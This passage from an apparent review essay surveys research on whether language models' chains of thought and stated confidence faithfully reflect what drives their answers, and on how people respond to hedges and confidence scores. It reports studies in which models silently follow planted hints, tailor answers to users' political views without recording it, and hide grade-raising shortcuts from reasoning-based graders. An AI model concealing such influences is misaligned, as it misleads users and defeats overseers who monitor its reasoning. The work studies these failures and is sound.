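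Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because that would require already understanding the model. Human ratings therefore measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the process it describes, so they recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness.

### Before or after the answer

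A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input for the next token, so the chain can affect the answer. An explanation that the user requests afterwards can't affect that answer, because it already exists. Reasoning models usually produce a chain of thought and then a shorter reply, which may contain its own justification.

A model that writes its reasoning before its answer may not use that reasoning to reach the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model had already settled on its conclusion when it wrote the reasoning. They add that post-hoc reasoning may still be faithful, and that reasoning that affects the answer may be unfaithful.

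A model's later explanation can also disagree with its chain of thought. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted invented reasons into models' chains of thought, such as a reason to leave Einstein out of an answer. The inserted reasons affected the models' answers, but the models did not disclose them.

### Early experiments

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added misleading features to prompts, such as a suggested answer from a supposed expert. The features changed models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of the simple view that the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer. That view is wrong if similar reasoning leads to different answers depending on the misleading feature.

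Lanham and colleagues had a 175-billion-parameter model answer eight sets of multiple-choice questions, then cut each chain of thought short at different points and asked for the answer again. The last column below shows roughly the average chance that a shortened chain led to a different answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting the chain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
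| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 82% | 84% | 0.07 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 |

Replacing the chain of thought with dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning did not come from the extra computation alone. On most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on the reasoning they had written.

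However, the scores in the last column fall almost in step as accuracy in the first column rises. When a model gets 96% of questions right without reasoning, reasoning has little to change, so a low score may show only that the questions were easy. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, which examined whether the results hold for other models, raises the same objection in its title.

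### Hints that go unmentioned

Chen and colleagues ran the best-known test of reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions and measured how often the chain of thought mentioned a hint that had changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

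Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged relying on the hint.

| Hint | Chains that acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
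| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the variation. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the figure Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed.

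The final replies mentioned the hints much less often than the chains of thought did. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but replies are also shorter, and training may favour replies that argue for the answer. Someone who sees only the reply usually gets an explanation that omits the hint.

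### Models from 2026

People rarely plant hints for the assistants they use, but an assistant may come across its user's opinions in emails or notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested this situation with 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. In one scenario, a county board had to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model had evidence of the user's political views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as Slack messages, from which the model had to infer the views.

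Among answers that matched the user's views, the researchers measured how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. Every model recorded this less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a user message, and the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also recorded it less often when the evidence was raw material.

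The share of all answers that match the user's views without any record of tailoring is

unrecorded = share that match × (1 − share of those with a record)

If half the answers match and 40% of those have a record, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) match without a record. This share was higher for every model when the evidence came from a tool. A warning that someone would monitor the reasoning changed that difference by at most 7 percentage points for any model.

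Some of the matches not mentioned in the chain of thought may be coincidences. Each scenario had versions for both sides, and 43% to 58% of answers matched the user's views, depending on the condition. A model that ignored those views and took a side would also match about half the time, and there would be no tailoring to mention in its chain of thought. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases where the model took no firm position without the evidence. The differences between conditions are therefore more informative than the rates.

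There is less evidence on the leading commercial models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results but measure faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind does not report faithfulness systematically in its safety reports.

### Reasoning that the model needs

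A model can use the professor's opinion without working anything out, so it has no need to write about the opinion. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested what happens when a hint does require work. It gave three models mathematics questions they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a hint to the answer. A right answer therefore indicated that the model had used the hint. Some hints were trivial, while others were puzzles, such as an email that gave the answer as 4 more than the solution to a brainteaser.

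METR examined 21,272 responses in which the model could not have used the clue without a chain of thought. Only three of the chains plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

This standard is looser than the one in the hint tests. In METR's example, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it saw the numbers in a dream before doing the sum. The response passes because it shows the calculation, even though it gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required the chain to mention the clue, the models often failed even on complex clues.

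Visible steps may still be enough to catch a model using a clue. A second model, given only the question and the response, detected 99.3% of the responses that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. If 1% of responses used a clue, about a fifth of the flags would be correct.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar effect of difficulty without using hints. They trained a probe to predict a model's final answer from its hidden states partway through the reasoning. They also had another model read the same unfinished reasoning and judge whether it indicated an answer yet.

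On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the text revealed it. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe gave one option more than 90% confidence from the start, yet the model's chain of thought went through all four options three times. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate. The average difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

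However, some expressions of doubt did reflect real uncertainty. Reconsidering, backtracking and sudden realisations were less than half as common in chains where the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above (0.020 per step) as in other chains (0.045).

A chain of thought therefore gives better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple bias. This limitation is serious because a model can defer to a user's opinion or an authority without a long calculation.

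### Do hint tests measure faithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. An explanation that leaves out one influence may still describe the others accurately. In three small models, at least 80% of the chains that accompanied a hint-driven answer did not mention the hint. But when the researchers replaced those chains with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and hint, which shows that the chains affected the answer even though they omitted the hint.

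They then separated two routes by which a hint can raise the probability, p, of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(with hint, original chain) − p(no hint, original chain)

indirect effect = p(no hint, chain written under the hint) − p(no hint, original chain)

The indirect effect of the professor hint differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three question sets. The hint had influenced the reasoning, which then influenced the answer.

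This is good evidence that such reasoning can affect the model's answer, but it doesn't make the explanation much safer for a reader to trust. If a model argues for B because a professor favoured B, the argument may well affect its answer, but the reader still doesn't learn why the model argued for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains for each question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the share reached nearly 90% with 16 samples. They see the increase as a sign of incompleteness, but the chance of at least one mention rises with more samples whenever a chain can mention the hint. If each chain independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, at least one of 16 chains would do so 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a user who read only one chain would see no mention of it 87% of the time.

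The share of chains of thought rated faithful also depends on how they are judged. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search rated 74.4% of the chains faithful, the search combined with a panel of three language models rated 82.6% faithful, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated 69.7% faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first for faithfulness under the combined method and seventh under Claude. Much of the disagreement was over the professor hint, which a chain can mention without showing that the answer depended on it.

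Tests that don't use hints also have problems. One measure in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) is based on how much a model's output changes without its chain of thought. It gave the worse score to the model known to be more faithful.

A more practical test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that explanations from every model tested helped other models make these predictions. The best explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of degrees of faithfulness, since an explanation can leave most errors uncorrected and still be informative.

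### Stated confidence as a self-report

A stated confidence such as "I'm 90% sure" is also a statement about the model, so it can be unfaithful too. Faithfulness differs from calibration. Suppose a model's internal state corresponds to a confidence of 0.95, but only 70% of the answers it gives in that state are right. If the model states 0.95, its report is faithful but overconfident, whereas if training has taught it to state 0.70, its report is calibrated but doesn't match the internal state.

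Several studies have found that hidden states or output probabilities indicate errors better than stated confidence does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a small forecasting model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe of its hidden states. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% came true 70% of the time. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90% across 19 levels and types of image damage, including one where its accuracy was 22%. Its internal confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.99.

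Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, studied doubt expressed in words. They subtracted a model's average hidden state on questions it answered confidently from its average on questions it answered hesitantly. Adding this direction to the hidden states made answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more assertive. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

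They then used this direction to make the model's wording match its semantic entropy more closely. Averaged over three sets of questions, hallucinations fell from 32.4% of responses to 25.7%, correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%. The intervention added no knowledge, so hallucinations fell because the model's wording reflected its uncertainty better.

Probe results don't establish that models hide their real confidence, because a probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task instead of revealing what the hidden states represent. It also describes an experiment by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. Stated confidence may therefore reflect a model's commitment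 to its answer fairly well but its accuracy poorly.

Other findings are mixed. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites evidence that a model forms the basis of its stated confidence while answering and retains it until someone asks, so the number isn't simply generated on request. But *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. It is therefore not purely a readout of a state formed earlier. In the task studied for *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), stated confidence mainly reflected whether the output looked plausible, even when an error in an earlier step was detectable from the hidden states.

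One remedy is to train the model to state what a probe finds. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) does this for reasoning models, so people can use them without the probe. Training a model to state its confidence doesn't always work. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state confidence based on agreement among its samples. It reports a negative result for the preregistered method and a positive one only for a later modification.

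### Does reasoning first improve stated confidence?

Reasoning can reveal a problem before a model states its confidence. The reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested were generally better calibrated than the chat models, but the two groups also differed in ability and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

More reasoning can also make replies more decisive. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on questions that take a claim for granted. Reasoning models were 2% to 11% more accurate on average than models without reasoning, but they gave fewer neutral responses and did worse on partly true claims. Their chains of thought expressed uncertainty in 57% of cases. When asked to validate a claim, they tended to recall supporting evidence and build on it, which could lead them to a confident wrong answer.

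Reasoning therefore seems to help when a model uses it to test an answer, but may do harm when the model uses it to find arguments for one. A better experiment would compare the same model with reasoning on and off, and measure discrimination as well as calibration.

### Putting uncertainty on explanations

If an explanation may be unfaithful, a score for how far to trust it would be useful. An obvious way to get one is to sample several explanations and see whether they agree. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and argues that faithfulness tests should therefore not rely on a single run.

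But agreement between explanations does not measure faithfulness. In the chemistry example, the model might follow the professor ten times and give the account of reaction rates every time. The explanations would agree, and all would be unfaithful. Another model might solve a problem by algebra in six runs and by trial and error in four, and describe its method accurately each time. Its explanations would be faithful even though they disagreed.

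A useful score would estimate the probability that a particular explanation is faithful. To check its calibration, researchers would need explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. Hint tests provide some, but only for influences that the researchers planted, and the score might not work for other influences. Young cites Tanneru and colleagues, who found that faithful reasoning is inherently hard to produce and to verify.

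Uncertainty estimates are more immediately useful for the faithfulness rates that studies publish. If Young's 10,276 cases were independent, the 95% margin of error for a rate of 69.7% would be about 0.9 points either way. But changing the judge moved the rate by as much as 12.9 points, so reporting only the statistical margin would make a study's result look far more precise than it is.

### Right answers by the wrong route

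Many researchers treat a chain of thought as an explanation of how the model works. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that in 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, researchers also regarded them as a way to interpret models, including in 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI.

Explanations that do not show how the answer was reached can undermine a test that grades reasoning as well as answers. Suppose a model can solve 70 of 100 questions, but the test file's metadata contains the answers, and the model copies 20 more from there. It scores 90. A grader reads the chains of thought and rejects any right answer whose reasoning mentions the metadata. If the model mentions the metadata for 70% of the copied answers, the grader rejects 14 of them and credits the model with 76. If it does so for only 2%, the grader will probably reject none and conclude that the model solved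 all 90 by sound reasoning.

The lower figure may be more accurate for shortcuts that lead to right answers. Young describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Someone reading the model's reasoning may therefore miss the shortcuts that raise its score. Removing the metadata and running the test again would work better, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

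### Choosing a remedy

A confidence score can't make an unfaithful explanation faithful. If the professor is right 95% of the time and the model always gives the professor's answer, a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but the explanation about reaction rates is still false as an account of how the model reached its answer. That may not matter to a user who only needs the right answer, but it matters a great deal to a judge who relies on a model's stated reasons when assessing whether a defendant will reoffend. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case.

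Someone who suspects a particular influence can test it directly by changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. A hospital could remove the referring doctor's opinion from a case and ask the model for the diagnosis again. Developers can also make the chain of thought available, since it often includes influences that the reply leaves out. Neither method requires a measure of uncertainty, and neither is likely to reveal an influence that nobody thought to test and the model didn't write down.

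Stated confidence is the exception, because an unfaithful report of confidence is itself an uncertainty estimate. Developers can test it against graded answers and, if they have access to the model's hidden states, compare it with those as well.

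## How people respond to stated confidence and explanations

The fourth premise in the case for uncertainty quantification is that people make better decisions when they receive a confidence score. Even an accurate score is useful only if it changes what someone does, so testing this premise requires studying the people as well as the model.

### What readers believe about a model's answers

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared a model's internal confidence with what readers believed about its answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and usually the model's explanation. The readers estimated the probability that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models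 got only 50% to 63% of them right.

The table shows how well the models and the readers separated right answers from wrong ones in the first experiment, in which 122 people saw the models' ordinary explanations.

| Model and questions | AUROC, model's internal confidence | AUROC, readers' estimates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
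| GPT-4o mini, short trivia answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence predicted their errors fairly well, but readers were only slightly better than chance at spotting them. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did about as well as other readers. For GPT-3.5, their estimates had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the others.

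The other 179 people took part in a second experiment, which varied the wording. Each answer began with a phrase such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and the short ones had a median of 34.

Readers trusted answers with longer explanations more, but the extra text did not help them find errors (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). An explanation can therefore raise trust just by being long, whether or not it is faithful.

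### Better beliefs, same answers

The opening phrases strongly affected readers' estimates. Steyvers and colleagues had assigned the phrases without regard to the model's confidence, so they could simulate a model whose wording matched its confidence by keeping only the estimates from cases where the two agreed, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved for all three models.

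This is good evidence that readers can use an honest statement of confidence. However, matching the wording to the model's confidence did not make readers' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate.

The readers had few ways to act on their doubts. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 0.4 and the other three options 0.2 each. A is probably wrong, so a reader who sees these scores has reason to look further, but A is still the best choice for someone who doesn't know the subject. Across the multiple-choice experiments, readers kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, their answers were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to the same questions.

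### Hedges when people can look things up

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most participants also saw answers from an AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong. Two groups saw hedges on half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me...") or in impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

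| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges produced a statistically significant improvement over the AI without hedges. The hedges appeared at random, so they did not indicate which answers were wrong. Disagreeing more often at random would not have helped, because the AI was right exactly half the time. The improvement must have come from people's own knowledge or research. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

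People in that group were about as accurate on unhedged answers (73.6%) as on hedged ones (75.7%). Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. Such general caution is useful when an AI is wrong half the time, but it does not vary with the confidence of each answer.

The group without AI did best because this AI was so unreliable. When the AI was right, people who saw its unhedged answers got 88.5% of the questions right, compared with 77.9% for people without it. When it was wrong, those who saw its answers got 33.0% right, compared with 64.7% for those without it. If those rates stayed the same, access to the AI would help once it was right more than about 75% of the time.

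### Scores that replace checking

A numerical score did not help in a similar experiment. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on words the model had given a low probability.

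Accuracy was 65.7% without any uncertainty display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The word shading increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The increase was about 6 percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

The scores for each step reduced checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty, and they also searched the web less often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display let people judge reliability without going to another source. If so, people relied on the scores instead of doing the checks that the scores should have prompted.

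However, the researchers deliberately left the model's confidence scores unchanged, including overconfident ones, so the result may reflect poor scores as much as people's failure to use them.

### Doctors and supporting citations

Doctors can also misjudge which AI answers to trust. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

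The study used citations instead of confidence scores, but the citations had a similar effect. The AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most physicians thought a source supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the others. Perceived support was therefore a useful but imperfect signal, and it sometimes misled physicians. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

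The numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the sources supported the answers. Some wrong answers may have been so convincing that they changed physicians' minds and also made the sources look supportive. Still, the result suggests that expertise doesn't remove the problem.

### Words and numbers

People disagree widely about what words for probability mean. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The meaning also depends on what the word describes. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common.

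Expressing confidence as a word rather than a number can change a user's decision. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in an answer and its users check anything below 80%. If the model's output includes "70%", they will all check the answer. If it uses "likely", users who take that to mean 65% will check, but those who take it to mean 85% will not.

*Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases.

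| Phrase | People relied on the answer |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The large differences between phrases in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) are convincing, but the small ones may be chance. All the published percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. People relied on answers beginning "I would answer it's" as much as on those beginning "I'm fairly sure it's", so they seem to treat a plain answer as a fairly confident one.

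When a person says "65%", listeners usually treat it as approximate, but a model that gives the same figure may appear to have calculated it. Some readers also find percentages hard to use. Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers.

The phrasing can also suggest where the doubt comes from. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 21% of people who saw "I'm not sure" blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. This may help explain why the first-person hedges had more effect.

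### What a model's hedges lack

People can learn what a close colleague means by "probably" because individuals tend to use such words consistently. Ulmer and colleagues argue that language models lack this consistency. They asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The situation changed how often the models expressed uncertainty, whether they used words or numbers, and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The calibration error in their tests was as high as 44%.

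Listeners also consider why a speaker sounds unsure or certain. An employee may hedge to be polite to a manager, and a salesperson may sound certain to close a sale. A model learns these ways of speaking from its training text, so its tone can mislead readers who interpret it as they would a person's.

Ulmer and colleagues want models to use the same expressions for similar probabilities, explain why they are uncertain, and adapt to each user's knowledge and tolerance for risk. Adapting to each user could conflict with using consistent expressions. A model could safely change its wording for a nervous user, but its confidence would depend on who was asking if it also changed its estimate.

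### What an 80% threshold lets through

Checking an answer takes effort, so it is worthwhile only when an error is likely or costly enough. If a check costs 1 unit and always finds an error, and an unnoticed error costs L, a user should check when

(1 − p) × L > 1

where p is the probability that the answer is right. With L = 5, this means checking every answer with a probability below 0.8.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 195 are wrong. The last two columns show the confidence that a calibrated version and an overconfident version would state for the same answers.

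| Answers | Share right | Errors | Calibrated confidence | Overconfident version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 95% | 30 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 70% | 75 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 150 | 40% | 90 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With the calibrated version, the user checks 400 answers and 30 errors pass unchecked. With the overconfident version, the user checks only 150 and 105 errors pass unchecked. The total loss from checks and errors rises from 550 units to 675, even though the model gives the same answers.

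A constant confidence of 0.805 would also be calibrated, but the user would check nothing and miss all 195 errors, for a loss of 975 units.

The user's behaviour matters about as much as the model's calibration. If a user of the calibrated model checked only a random half of the 400 flagged answers, about 112 errors would get through, slightly more than if a user of the overconfident model followed the rule.

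### Do people ignore confidence scores?

Outside experiments, hedges seem to have little effect on what people type next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations in which a user replied to a claim that could be checked. After a hedged answer, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to users who carried on was 1.10 times as high as after other answers. The corresponding ratio for users who disputed the answer was 1.04 times as high.

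Those figures may miss a lot of checking, because the records don't show whether a user opened a search engine. The users also chose their own questions, so hedged and unhedged answers may have differed in other ways. But the effect of a score was also small in a controlled experiment. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who received no explanation rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's certainty was high and 5.68 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions.

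The phrase "I am not sure" strongly affected readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, so people clearly don't ignore every signal. But those readers had to give a probability each time, which made them think about reliability. Someone using a chatbot to finish a task may never do that.

### Too many hedges and too few

If a model hedges every answer, users can't tell which ones to check, and they may learn to ignore the hedges. General warnings have a similar weakness. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of 500 people seeking health information, risk warnings lowered average trust in language models from 3.13 to 2.73 out of 5 but made no significant difference to people's confidence in deciding when to rely on a model.

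A model could hedge only when its confidence is low. In the threshold example, hedging on the 400 least certain answers would flag 165 of the 195 errors, while hedging on all 1,000 would not help users tell which answers were more likely to be wrong. It is less clear whether users would keep responding to selective hedges, because the experiments with medical questions gave each person only eight questions, too few to show what happens after months of use.

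Training on human preferences pushes models towards confident answers. Ulmer and colleagues cite evidence that reward models, which predict human preferences during training, give negative scores to statements with hedges. Developers may also worry that hedging will lose them users. In the study by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges made people more accurate but reduced their intention to trust the system from 3.25 to 2.91 out of 5.

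Developers can change what they reward, as Damani and colleagues did by adding a penalty for miscalibration. Research on human speakers also suggests that confident speakers lose credibility when listeners discover their mistakes, while hedged statements build more durable trust. But users who never check a model's answers may not discover its mistakes, and may keep preferring the more confident model.

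### When a program receives the score

Software can also act on confidence scores. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) describes applications in which a language model operates other software, for example to order groceries or book flights, with nobody supervising each step. Such an application could search the web or pass the question to a stronger model whenever confidence fell below a threshold. It would apply the threshold every time, however long the model's explanation was.

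A program also doesn't need a score that people can understand. Its developer can use graded answers to set a threshold on semantic entropy or any other score that ranks answers well. In the example above, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would make the overconfident version as useful as the calibrated one, because the program would again check 400 answers and miss 30 errors.

With a simple threshold rule, the program would still accept any error that its score failed to flag, including a confident answer that a person might recognize as absurd.

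Another language model can also misread confidence if it receives it as text, as in Saxena and Upadhyay's experiment with inserted sentences. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary code compare the score with the threshold.

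## How far tests of uncertainty methods can be trusted

Developers can use published tests to choose a confidence score before setting a threshold on it. These tests rely on benchmarks and automatic grading, so they can have the same faults that researchers cite when arguing for uncertainty quantification. The evidence for the third premise, that some score separates right answers from wrong ones, is only as reliable as the labels marking answers right or wrong.

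### The standard test

In the standard test, a model answers questions that have reference answers. A program compares each answer with its reference and labels it right or wrong. Researchers then measure how well an uncertainty score, computed without the references, predicts the labels.

Here are six invented answers. The last column contains one labelling error, for answer B.

| Answer | Confidence | Length in words | Truth | Program's label |
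| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 3 | Right | Right |
| B | 0.8 | 40 | Right | Wrong |
| C | 0.7 | 5 | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | 0.6 | 8 | Right | Right |
| E | 0.4 | 30 | Wrong | Wrong |
| F | 0.3 | 12 | Wrong | Wrong |

The AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence. When the answers are labelled correctly, there are nine such pairs. A and B each have higher confidence than all three wrong answers, while D has higher confidence than E and F but lower confidence than C. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89.

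A rejection curve uses the same information, but discards the least confident answers first and tracks the accuracy of the rest. Accuracy starts at 50%, then rises to 60% without F and to 75% without E and F. Removing D as well lowers it to 67%, because D was right. The prediction rejection ratio summarises the curve. *Why Don't You Know?* stops the curve once 75% of the answers have been discarded, because nobody would use a system that rejected everything.

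The program labels two answers right and four wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in six of them, so the AUROC drops to 0.75, although the answers and confidence scores haven't changed.

### Labels based on word overlap

Many tests use ROUGE-L, a measure developed for grading summaries, to label answers as correct or incorrect. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of the answer and the share of the reference that this sequence covers. When a one-word reference appears in an answer of L words, the score is 2/(L + 1). "The capital of France is Paris" therefore scores 2/7, or 0.29, against the reference "Paris", and the common threshold of 0.3 labels this correct answer as incorrect.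 The wrong date "14 March 1912" scores 0.67 against the reference "12 March 1912" and is labeled correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared these labels with human judgement. Three people graded 200 answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. ROUGE-L had a kappa of 0.14 with the human grades, while GPT-4o mini, used as a judge, had 0.72. The study deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE-L would probably do better on an ordinary sample.

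The study then tested six detection methods with both kinds of label. These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B on questions from Google searches.

| Method | ROUGE-L labels | Labels from GPT-4o mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| eRank (hidden states) | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Eigenscore (hidden states) | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.72 | 0.65 |
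| LogDet (hidden states) | 0.63 | 0.51 |

Semantic entropy moves from fourth place to first, and perplexity loses about three quarters of its advantage over chance. The study's abstract gives the largest drop as 45.9%, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower score. Perplexity's score fell by 31% of its original value.

Labelling answers by word overlap doesn't always inflate a method's score. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three sets of questions, semantic entropy and perplexity both did slightly better with the judge's labels, and the score for length-normalised entropy rose from 0.55 to 0.62. Readers therefore can't correct older results by a fixed amount.

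### How length distorts the rankings

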